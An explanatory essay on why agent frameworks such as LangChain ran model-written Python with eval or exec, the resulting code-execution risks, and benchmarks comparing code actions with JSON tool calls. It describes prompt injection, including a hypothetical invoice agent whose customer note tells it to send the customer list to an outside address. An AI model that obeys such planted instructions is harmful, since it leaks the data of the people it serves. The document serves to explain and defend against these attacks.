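# Why agent frameworks run model output as code, and the safer designs

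## Models, agent frameworks and interpreters

An agent framework is a software library that connects a language model to tools and data. It sends prompts to the model, reads the replies and carries out the actions they call for, such as looking up a record or sending an email. LangChain, first released in 2022, is among the best known. Many frameworks have carried out some of those actions by passing text written by the model to a Python interpreter, a program that reads and runs source code. Anyone who could influence the text could then run commands on the server. Developers have since built several alternatives, which differ in how much they let a model do and how much harm they leave possible.

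A language model takes in text, the prompt, and produces more text. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that the model uses patterns in its training data to compute which character, word or sequence of words is likely to come next. The output may be prose, a table or program code, but it is always text. A model cannot open a file or query a database itself. If it writes "send this email", an email is sent only if another program reads the reply and acts on it.

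### One request through a framework

LangChain's documentation defines an agent as "a model calling tools in a loop until a given task is complete". The framework is the separate program that runs this loop, and a tool is typically an ordinary function that a developer has written and described to the model. The loop owes much to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google. The researchers gave a large model a few worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions, and the model continued in the same format. For factual questions, it could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within that page, or finish with an answer. The result of each search or lookup went back into the prompt as an "observation".

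Combining reasoning with acting improved accuracy on one of two factual tests. On Fever, a test of checking factual claims, the combined method scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, it scored slightly lower, at 27.4% against 29.4%. A stronger reason to give models tools for looking things up came from a sample of HotpotQA answers that the researchers checked by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of the failures of the combined method.

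The programmer Simon Willison rebuilt this loop from scratch in March 2023. His code, published in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, is a few dozen lines long, short enough for a reader to follow one request from start to finish.

The program puts a template, a fixed block of text, ahead of every question it sends to the model. The template describes a loop of Thought, Action, PAUSE and Observation, lists three actions (a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a search of Willison's blog) and gives a short sample session. The user's question follows. In one of the published runs, it is "Fifteen * twenty five". The model's reply includes a sentence to the effect that the question needs a calculation, then a line with the action's name, `calculate`, and its input, `15 * 25`.

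The program then parses the reply by splitting it into lines and looking for one that begins with "Action:", followed by a name and some input. It looks up the name in a table of known actions and calls the matching function with the input, or stops with an error if the name isn't there. The function returns 375, and the program sends that number to the model as the next message, labelled "Observation". The model's second reply contains an answer and no action line, so the loop ends. The program also limits the loop to five turns.

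The model receives the template, the question and the tool's result as one stretch of text, and the labels in this exchange have no special standing. In another of Willison's runs, the model's own reply included a line beginning "Observation", although no tool had produced it.

Newer frameworks generally replace the search for an "Action:" line with a structured tool call. This is a reply that names one registered function and gives its arguments as data, usually in JSON, a plain text format for named values. The loop has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code for that tool, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either a final answer or further calls. LangChain's *create_agent* function repeats the cycle until a reply contains no tool calls, with a default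 limit of 9,999 steps. In both, the model only returns the function call and the developer's code runs the function, as Microsoft's training page *Use the functions tool* also explains. The developer therefore controls what a reply can cause by choosing which functions to offer and what they do with their input.

### What eval and exec do

The body of Willison's calculator is a single line that passes the model's text to Python's built-in `eval` function. In notes on the code, Willison calls this use of `eval` "so dangerous" and recommends replacing it with a WebAssembly sandbox, which limits what the code inside it can reach. LangChain's early math chain also passed model text to Python.

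`eval` computes a string as a Python expression and returns the value. Given `3 * 7`, it returns 21. `exec` runs statements, so its input can define functions, run loops and import libraries, and it returns no value. Evaluating text, in this sense, means having an interpreter run it. Using `eval` as a calculator is risky because it accepts any Python expression, not just arithmetic. A function call is an expression, so the text can call any function available to it, including functions that open files or start other programs.

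According to Python's documentation, code passed to `eval` or `exec` runs in the scope of the program that called it and can use that program's variables, unless the developer specifies a separate set. The entries for both functions now carry the warning "This function executes arbitrary code." DanielRuf (2024), a GitHub user, pointed out in May 2024 that the documentation had no warning about unsafe use of either function, and said that a blog post on code injection caused by generative AI had prompted the request. Developers can also pass `eval` a reduced set of built-in functions, which some might mistake for a safeguard. In March 2026, Python's maintainers merged a documentation change by StanFromIreland (2026) that addresses this misreading, *Warn that overriding \_\_builtins\_\_ for eval is not a security mechanism*.

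The larger problem lies outside the language, in how the operating system controls access. An operating system runs each program as a process under a user account, and it generally grants or refuses a request for a file according to that account, regardless of who wrote the code that made the request. Code passed to `eval` runs inside the framework's process, so it can read the same files as the framework, open the same network connections and use any passwords and access keys the process holds. OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a manual page for programmable cameras, states that the input can do "anything the calling script could do".

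Security researchers call this kind of access ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. For example, when a program calls the Unix function for opening a file, it presents no credential with its request, and the request either succeeds or fails.

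Ambient authority makes programs prone to a mistake called the "confused deputy". A deputy is a program that manages authority from more than one source, and it is confused when someone manipulates it into using that authority wrongly. In the classic example, which Miller and colleagues retell, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites it.

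An agent that runs model output as code is in much the same position as the compiler. The calculator needs no files, network or passwords to do arithmetic, but it can use all of them because the process it runs in can. Current advice takes this access into account. In August 2026 Willison (2026) endorsed a list of precautions for people who run agents, which includes keeping home directories, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and cloud credentials out of the agent's environment.

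### Data, code and prompt injection

This would matter little if only trustworthy people could influence the model's text. Whether others can influence it too is a new form of an old problem. Programs have long had trouble separating data they should only store or display from code they should run.

The familiar case is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website builds each query by pasting a visitor's typed text into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command with placeholders and the program sends the values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as part of the command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,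 a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

In the same way, an agent's prompt template pastes the developer's instructions together with a user's question, a web page or a tool's result, and sends the combined text to the model. Prompt injection is text placed in that input which makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. The flaw became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a passage into French but followed a competing instruction in the passage instead. Willison (2022) named the attack a day later in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

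No one has found an equivalent of the parameterised query for prompt injection. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". More than three years later, David C gave a reason to expect this to remain the case. A database engine treats commands and values differently, so a developer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it simply predicts the next token (a small piece of text) from all the text so far. Training and careful marking of untrusted text can make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks they may never rule it out. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and focusing on limiting what the rest of the system will do in response to its output.

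In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Here the attacker needs no access to the system and instead leaves the text somewhere the system is likely to read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared code library. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chat service and on code-completion tools. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) uses a definition that fits agents closely, treating the developer's prompt as trusted and everything from an external source, including whatever a tool returns, as untrusted.

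Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison is an analogy for a chatbot, but it is close to literal in a framework that runs the model's replies as code, because an outsider's text can shape those replies. According to David C, the worst outcome of prompt injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. If one of those tools is an unrestricted Python interpreter, the worst outcome is remote code execution, in which an outsider gets a server to run code of their choice. Public records of software vulnerabilities include such cases.

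### An agent that chases unpaid invoices

Suppose a company's agent can read the accounts database and send email. A clerk gives it the routine job of emailing a reminder to every customer with an unpaid invoice above 1,000 pounds. The agent has to fetch the invoices, select the unpaid ones above that amount, find each customer's address, and write and send one message per customer.

Each invoice also has a note field, which the company fills with whatever the customer typed on the order form. One note contains an instruction to send the customer list to an address outside the company. The database returns this note along with the amounts and due dates, the framework adds it all to the prompt, and the model may then follow the note as readily as the clerk's request. This is an indirect injection. The clerk and the developer are both honest, and the attacker only had to place an order.

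If the framework evaluates Python that the model writes, the attack may expose more than the customer list, and worse, because the same code could read the database password or any other file open to the process. The server is much safer if the framework instead offers only two fixed functions, one to read invoices and customer records and one to send email, because the model's text no longer reaches an interpreter. But even a design that completely prevents remote code execution can leave the customer list open to theft, because the theft requires only customer data and outgoing email, and the clerk needs both to do its job.

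Ways of acting on a model's replies can be compared on this job by three measures. The first is what the design can express, meaning whether the agent can filter, repeat a step for each customer, combine results, and handle variations the developer did not foresee, such as skipping customers who have already had a reminder this week. The second is the burden on developers, which consists of code to write and maintain, extra infrastructure to run, and delay or fees when a job takes many calls to the model. The third is the residual attack surface, meaning what an attacker can still do or attack when the defence is working as designed. For the invoice agent, that includes misuse of the email function and any flaws in the defence itself, since a sandbox is also software that someone can attack.

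Plain `exec` can express anything that Python can, including every step of the invoice job in one short program, and the developer needs about one line of code to use it. Its residual attack surface is everything the process can access.

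## Why early frameworks ran model output as Python

Developers first connected language models to a Python interpreter because the models were bad at arithmetic. The models of 2022 could often interpret a word problem and find the steps to solve it, but then make mistakes in the calculations. Python does arithmetic reliably, and some of those models could already write it.

On 10 September 2022 Riley Goodside, posting as goodside (2022), shared a prompt that began "You are GPT-3, and you can't do math" and told the model to answer calculation questions by writing Python. Goodside pasted the code into an interpreter by hand and pasted the result back, explaining that GPT-3 would get the result wrong if it tried to predict it. As the thread spread, Goodside added a warning not to try this "outside of a security sandbox", because the same prompt would produce code to wipe a hard drive if asked.

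### Program-Aided Language Models

Two months later, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general method, PAL (Program-Aided Language models), and tested it against chain-of-thought prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few questions with solutions worked out in words, and the model reasons through a new question in the same style before stating an answer.

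PAL keeps the worked examples but writes their solutions as short Python programs and leaves out the final answers. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23 as `money_initial`, then subtracts the product of `bagels` and `bagel_cost` from it. A new question follows the examples, and the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it. An ordinary Python interpreter then runs that program to produce the answer.

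Gao and colleagues tested PAL on 13 tasks: eight sets of school maths problems, three tests of reasoning about objects and dates, and two tasks that call for a procedure, such as counting the vegetables in a list. Using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, PAL beat chain-of-thought prompting on all 13. The best-known test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The researchers also made a harder version, GSM-HARD, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

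| Method, all using Codex | GSM8K | GSM-HARD |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| PAL | 72.0% | 61.2% |

PAL's score was the best GSM8K result in 2022 for a model working from a few examples and answering once. PaLM-540B, a much larger Google model, had scored 56.9% with chain of thought. But PAL's lead on the original questions was modest, and it shrank to 2.4 points (80.4% against 78.0%) when the researchers took 40 attempts per question and chose the most common answer.

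The large gap on GSM-HARD is better evidence that arithmetic was the weak point. The researchers compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought solutions and found that in 16 the reasoning was nearly identical for small and large numbers, so the model set up the problem the same way and then miscalculated. However, most of the GSM-HARD answer key came from PAL's own programs with the new numbers put in, although the researchers checked 25 of these answers by hand and found no errors.

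Gao and colleagues' method, PAL, has the model write a program and an interpreter run it. When they had the model state the program's result itself, the GSM8K score fell to 23.2%. In earlier work, giving Codex a plain calculator had added only 2.3 percentage points to its score, against 6.4 for PAL. A calculator can't fix errors of reasoning like the paper's opening example of a chain-of-thought failure, in which a bakery takes back six unsold loaves and the model subtracts them from its stock when it should add them. Writing a program seems to have helped with some mistakes of this sort too, but only when something other than the model ran it.

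### How LangChain packaged the method

LangChain offered the technique as ready-made "chains", its name for fixed sequences of steps around a call to a model. The chain for arithmetic was `LLMMathChain`. According to LangChain's *llm_math* reference page, its developers "heavily borrowed" the code from a demo on Replit, a website for writing and running programs. The prompt template began with Goodside's sentence, followed by statements that the model tended to make up specific but wrong answers and that it now had access to Python.

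The example in LangChain's *LLM Math* is "What is 13 raised to the .3432 power?" The chain puts this question into the template, which sets out a format: a block of Python, a block for its output, and a line for the answer. The model replies with a two-line program:

```python
import math
print(math.pow(13, .3432))
```

The chain also tells the model's software to stop generating text where the output block would begin. Otherwise the model might fill that block with an invented result, which the chain was built to prevent. In an early version of the source code, LangChain then checks that the reply begins as a Python block, trims the markers from both ends and passes the rest to a component that runs it with `exec`. The program prints 2.4116004626599237, and the chain returns this with "Answer:" in front.

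For an easy question, the model could skip the program and write an "Answer:" line, which the chain returned unchanged. A reply with neither a program nor an "Answer:" line caused an error. The chain checked only the reply's format, so a block of Python that deleted files would have passed.

`PALChain` directly implemented the paper. In the example from LangChain's *PAL*, Cindy has four pets, Marcia has two more than Cindy, and Jan has three times as many as Marcia. The model writes a function that assigns 4 to `cindy_pets`, adds 2 for Marcia, multiplies by 3 for Jan and sums the three. The chain runs the function and returns 28.

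LangChain's data-table agents went further by running code inside the agent loop, where they could run it more than once. *Pandas Dataframe integration* demonstrates one that uses pandas, a Python library for handling tables, on a list of 891 Titanic passengers. When asked how many people had more than three siblings, the model wrote one line that filtered the table and counted the rows, and the agent returned 30. When asked for the square root of the average age, the model calculated the average, but its attempt to take the root failed because the program had not loaded Python's maths library. It then added an `import` line, tried again and got 5.45.

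That recovery shows why an unrestricted interpreter was attractive. The developers had not needed to plan for a square root. An agent of this kind could also select customers with unpaid invoices above 1,000 pounds in a single line of code. But the import and the filter both used the same code path, which *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) traced from the function that creates the agent to a call to `exec`.

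### The argument for running the code

The developers give part of their reasoning in LangChain's *Python REPL*, a page about the component that ran the code. For complex calculations, they write, "it can be better to have the LLM generate code" and run that code to get the answer. This explains why they wanted an interpreter, but the design also depended on an assumption about who would be using it. Set out in full, the argument would be:

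1. The model calculates badly.
2. Python calculates exactly.
3. The model writes Python well.
4. The developer is the only user.
5. Therefore, the framework should run the model's Python in its own process.

Models did calculate badly in 2022, but by 2026 "you can't do math" is no longer a fair description. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that models have produced a proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Plain arithmetic has improved too, though accuracy depends heavily on whether the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports tests that required the first 15 significant digits to be right. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication at its maximum reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimum. On raising numbers to powers,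 the kind of question LangChain had used as its example, it scored only 46.8% even at the maximum setting.

More recent models do better. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, consists of seven multiplication problems, each given five times, the largest with two nine-digit numbers. In results added on 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models cannot do five-digit multiplication when they are not allowed to write out any steps, although most get more than 90% of three-digit problems right under the same restriction. The two findings are compatible if the models with perfect scores reasoned before answering.

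Long numbers have remained a problem for some strong models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code execution switched on, because it usually added the numbers with a short Python script. These models date from 2025, and their successors may well make fewer mistakes. But Bolton and colleagues observe that production models still often use tools for larger calculations, and still make errors.

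The case for doing calculations outside the model is now weaker for school word problems, but still good for long numbers and awkward functions. It is strongest for tables, where the amount of data matters more than the difficulty of the arithmetic. A current model could perhaps average 891 ages by writing out the working, but one line of pandas does it almost instantly and would do the same for a million rows.

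Python handles whole numbers exactly and rounds most decimals after about 16 digits, which is accurate enough for nearly any user. However, an exact calculation can still answer the wrong question. PAL got 28% of GSM8K problems wrong even though Python did all the arithmetic. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini with code execution also made errors because it sometimes didn't use the tool and sometimes miscopied the number the tool returned.

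Early models varied in how well they wrote Python. Gao and colleagues found that `text-davinci-001`, an early OpenAI model, scored 8.6% on GSM8K with PAL and 26.5% with chain of thought, so writing programs lowered its score. Its successor, `text-davinci-002`, scored 65.8% with PAL and 46.9% with chain of thought. Models have become much better at programming since then, but a model that programs well can write harmful code as well as useful code. A high score on ordinary maths questions doesn't show what the model will write when a question is designed to trick it.

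The remaining assumption, about users, was true in the setting the method came from. Gao and colleagues ran programs that a model wrote to answer benchmark questions they had chosen themselves. Similarly, no outsider chooses the questions when a developer tries out `LLMMathChain` on a laptop, though the code might still do damage by accident.

When a developer puts the demo online, strangers supply the questions, though the code is the same. A user who raised the matter on LangChain's issue tracker had found several projects on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demos, that used the data-table agents despite the documentation's warning. In NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, the company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, describes the "naive assumption" that a maths template will make a model write only maths code. The team thought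 LangChain had provided these chains largely as examples of what the library could do. Someone had publicly reported the danger in the maths chain by 30 January 2023, and it later received a CVE, an entry in the public list of software vulnerabilities.

The assumption can also fail when the developer is the only user. If other people wrote some of the table, as customers write the notes in the invoice example, an indirect injection in their text can influence the code the model writes next.

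### Computation without the server's rights

Even if all four premises were true, they would not establish the conclusion. If a model calculates badly and Python calculates well, that is a reason to give the calculation to another program, but it does not determine what that program should be able to access. Gao and colleagues used a standard Python interpreter, though they wrote that it "can be any solver, interpreter or a compiler".

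Gao and colleagues' results count against replacing Python with a basic calculator, since word problems need named intermediate values and counting tasks may need lists and loops. They also had a good reason to prefer Python to a special-purpose language, because many more models were trained on it. These are reasons to have the model write Python, but not to run that Python with the ambient authority of the framework's process.

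LangChain later adopted something close to this distinction for arithmetic. It replaced `exec` in the maths chain with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* page now marks the class as deprecated and suggests a version based on tool calls. Tables are harder to restrict this way. The user who reported the Hugging Face projects pointed out that limiting the code to pandas would still leave an attacker many options, since pandas can read and write files. Even so, an agent that has already loaded its table can compute an average in a separate process with no passwords or network connection.

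Developers probably ran the code in the framework's own process largely because it was convenient. LangChain's developers described their component as a simple way to run the model's code "easily", and calling `exec` required no other infrastructure, unlike running the code in a separate environment. Liu and colleagues argue that conventional sandboxes tend to be too large for lightweight apps, and that tight restrictions could break features of the framework.

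LangChain's maintainers emphasised experiment and speed. In a post of 31 July 2023, LangChain (2023) said the library had "started off as highly experimental" and included many such uses because they were extending what was possible. The team was by then moving the risky components to a separate package, and hoped this would let it accept experimental features faster. In a GitHub discussion of the move, the maintainers also said they wanted contributors to be able to share experiments without anyone mistaking them for production-ready code. Both statements came after the security reports, so they are partly retrospective, but they are consistent with NVIDIA's impression that the chains were examples and with the borrowed demo code in `LLMMathChain`.

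Other developers built on the examples. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, tried using the pandas agent to answer plain-English questions about its ratings, such as which lightweight snowblower scored highest. According to its *Who’s Verifying the Verifier*, Consumer Reports hired a security firm to review the prototype, then reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter at all and began trying alternatives. Its engineers concluded that hard problems in model tooling can be overlooked because developers prefer new features and "quick wins".

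LangChain's maintainers eventually gave advice that contradicted the original design. In *Add security notices on PAL and CPAL experimental chains*, they called sandboxing Python a very hard problem and wrote that it had to happen outside the process running their package, which made it the user's responsibility. Yurtsev's later change, *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, added an `allow_dangerous_code` setting to the data-table agents. The setting is off by default, and developers must turn it on to use the agents.

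## Code as the format in which agents act

Developers first ran model output as code because models calculated badly, a reason that has weakened as models have improved. They also run it because a program can combine many tool calls in a single reply, and this reason has grown stronger since 2024.

A code action is a model reply written as a program. It calls tools as ordinary functions, so it can store their results in variables, loop over them and branch on them with `if`. With structured tool calls, the model has to read a result before it can write the next call that depends on it.

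### The invoice job in both formats

Suppose the invoice agent has three functions, `get_invoices`, `get_customer` and `send_email`. The database holds 400 invoices, and 40 customers have an unpaid one above 1,000 pounds. With structured calls, the model first asks for the invoices. The framework adds all 400 records to the prompt, and the model reads through them to pick out the 40 customers. It then requests each customer's record:

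```json
{"name": "get_customer", "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-114"}}
```

When the record comes back, the model copies the address into a `send_email` call. If the model makes one call per reply, the job takes 82 replies: one for the invoices, 40 for the addresses, 40 for the emails and a closing message to the clerk. Many models can now put several independent calls in one reply, which cuts the total to four.

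As a code action, the whole job fits in one short program:

```python
owed = {}
for inv in get_invoices():
    if inv["status"] == "unpaid" and inv["amount"] > 1000:
        owed.setdefault(inv["customer_id"], []).append(inv["number"])

for customer_id, numbers in owed.items():
    address = get_customer(customer_id)["email"]
    send_email(address, "Unpaid invoices: " + ", ".join(numbers))

print(len(owed), "reminders sent")
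```

The framework runs the program and gives the model the one printed line, and the model reports to the clerk.

| Format | Model replies | Times the model processes the 400 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Structured calls, one per reply | 82 | 81 |
| Structured calls, in batches | 4 | 3 |
| Code action | 2 | 0 |

The invoices count more than once because a model keeps no memory between requests. The framework sends the conversation again each time, and the model processes all of it again.

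The code action also keeps the customers' notes, including the one with a planted instruction, out of the prompt. This protection is incidental, and a program that printed whole records would undo it. The model also had to write `inv["status"]` before it had seen an invoice, so the program fails if the field has a different name in the database.

### CodeAct

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed code as a general format for agents' actions. Earlier projects had let models write code to control robots and game characters, usually with commands and prompts built for the purpose. In the paper's method, CodeAct, the model acts by writing Python. An interpreter runs the program and returns its output or error message, and the model can then revise its code.

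Wang and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and Apple, compared Python with JSON and a plain text format on 17 models. Eight were open models, which anyone can download, and nine were closed. Each task came from API-Bank, an existing test, and required a single call, so loops and variables could not help and any difference should reflect the model's familiarity with the format. Code was the best format for eight of the 17 models. Open models did especially badly with JSON. Llama 2 13B, for example, got 38.1% of calls right in Python and 8.5% in JSON. Closed models did well with JSON, and the researchers suspected that developers had trained these models to use it.

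To test combinations of calls, the researchers wrote M3ToolEval, a set of 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most of the tasks need several calls to several tools. The model could reply at most ten times per task, and its answer had to match the correct one exactly.

| Model | Success, code | Success, JSON | Turns, code | Turns, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 5.5 | 7.6 |
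| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% | 31.7% | 8.8 | 8.6 |

Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models and the fewest turns for 12. The success count slightly overstates code's advantage, because five of those 12 were open models that solved hardly any tasks, and for two of the five, code only tied for the highest rate, once at zero. The more important evidence comes from the stronger closed models, where the gaps were large. The best of them, the November GPT-4, scored 20.7 points higher with code than with plain text, its next-best format.

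### Code Mode and programmatic tool calling

Interest in code actions revived in 2025 because of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024 as an open standard for agents to discover and call outside tools. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server, and an agent may connect to dozens of them. Most frameworks put a description of every tool into the prompt, which takes up space in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

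*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes how the internet company Cloudflare dealt with this. Its software converts each server's tools into functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and gives the model a single tool, which runs TypeScript. The model's program runs in a sandbox with no internet access, can reach the outside only through those functions, and returns whatever it prints. Varda and Pai report that agents handled more tools, and more complex ones, this way, but they give no measurements.

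Cloudflare went further in 2026 with an MCP server for its whole programming interface, which has over 2,500 operations. In a second *Code Mode* post, Carey explains that the model sees two tools, `search` and `execute`, and writes JavaScript for both. Their descriptions take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million if the server described every operation separately. These figures measure the length of the tool descriptions, not how often agents complete their tasks.

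The best-known figure, a drop in token use from 150,000 to 2,000, is an illustration from Anthropic's November 2025 post on code execution with MCP. The post's example is an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. With structured calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, once as a result and once as an argument that the model has to write out. For a two-hour meeting, that could add 50,000 tokens.

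The post attributes the drop to 2,000 tokens to loading only the tool descriptions that the job needs, which a framework can do without code actions. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search tool that fetches descriptions on demand and works with structured calls. In its example, with more than 50 tools, the prompt shrinks from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700 before any work begins. The savings of 98.7% and 99.9% that the two companies quote are therefore poor measures of the value of code itself. Code adds the ability to keep intermediate results, such as the transcript or the 400 invoices, out of the prompt.

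With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, Claude writes a Python program that runs in a sandbox and pauses whenever it calls a tool. The developer's software supplies the result to the program, and Claude sees only the final output. In Anthropic's internal tests, average token use on complex research tasks fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on a test of knowledge retrieval, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on a benchmark that Anthropic's post calls GIA. The post does not describe the tasks or say how many there were.

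*Programmatic tool calling (PTC)*, a tutorial by Navid (2025), uses a task similar to the invoice job. Claude had to find which of eight engineers had overspent their travel budget, using invented expense records. Structured calls used 110,473 tokens and code used 15,919, but both versions made four requests to the model and took about 35 seconds. The structured version needed only four requests because Claude asked for all eight engineers' expenses in one reply. The code version could have needed fewer, but Claude stopped after its first program to look at the totals, then wrote another to check the budgets of the three people over the limit. This was a single run, chosen to show off the feature.

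Both companies sell what they recommend. Cloudflare rents out the sandbox, and Anthropic sells access to the model and the environment that runs the model's programs. Anthropic does acknowledge that, unlike structured calls, code actions need a secure environment with resource limits and monitoring.

### The "Bitter Lesson" comparison

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats on 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The researchers, from the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, took 309 questions from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments.

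For the JSON condition, they passed the function descriptions through the provider's normal tool interface. For the code condition, they gave the model a Python module with a stub for each function and asked for one script that called the stubs. Each stub simply returned its own arguments. For example, if the script called the circumference function for a circle of radius 7, the stub reported a call with radius 7 instead of calculating the circumference. An answer was correct only if it included every required call with the right arguments, and a script that crashed scored zero.

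The table gives accuracy on the main test and on a separate set of 52 chaining questions, in which each call depends on the one before.

| Model | Main, JSON | Main, code | Chaining, JSON | Chaining, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 94.2% |
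| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | 98.1% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.4% |
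| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON on the main test. But the average over all 14 is higher for JSON, at 78.6% against 77.0%, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini each scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. These three tended to write the characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so scripts of more than one line crashed. Without these three models, the average is 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON.

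Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation, but the dates fit only loosely. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had the line-break problem, while the older GPT-5-nano, from August 2025, did not. The largest gains, 10.6 points each for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, may come partly from those models being unusually poor at this test in JSON. Their JSON scores were well below GPT-4o's, and with code they scored only slightly above it. Most of the other differences are smaller than the margin of error, which is four or five points on each score.

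JSON scored higher than code on questions that needed several independent calls, 85.5% to 71.4%. The researchers attribute most of that gap to the same three models. Code scored higher on one group of questions from real users, 83.0% to 73.1%.

When models had to chain calls, seven did better with JSON, six did better with code, and GPT-5 tied. Patel and colleagues write that all five Anthropic models and all three GPT-5.6 models do at least as well with code as with JSON in each of their three additional tests, but the table contradicts this for Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sol and Terra. They found that code led by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, though few of the 52 questions require chains that long.

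The stubs are a bigger problem for this test. In one question, the model has to compute a circle's circumference and use it as the side of a square. The circumference stub returns only the radius, so the model's script calculates 2π × 7 itself and passes on the result. The test therefore leaves out the main advantage of using a program to chain calls, which is that it can pass on a value the model does not know, such as the customer's email address in the invoice program. The paper lists this among its limitations.

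**Parallel calls.** On 32 questions that needed between 7 and 48 independent calls, code matched or beat JSON for 13 of the 14 models, with ten of those tied at 100%. GPT-5 showed the clearest gain, from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with code, because with JSON it began to leave out calls when there were more than 13. In a further test with more calls, Claude Sonnet 5 using JSON made every call when there were up to 70, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and it failed completely at 100. With code, it was still perfect at 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol also managed 100 calls in JSON, so the limit depends on the model rather than the format.

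Code used more tokens than JSON for small batches of calls, because the instructions for writing scripts add tokens. The two formats used the same number of tokens at about 26 calls. At 48 calls, JSON used 5,097 tokens and code used 3,535.

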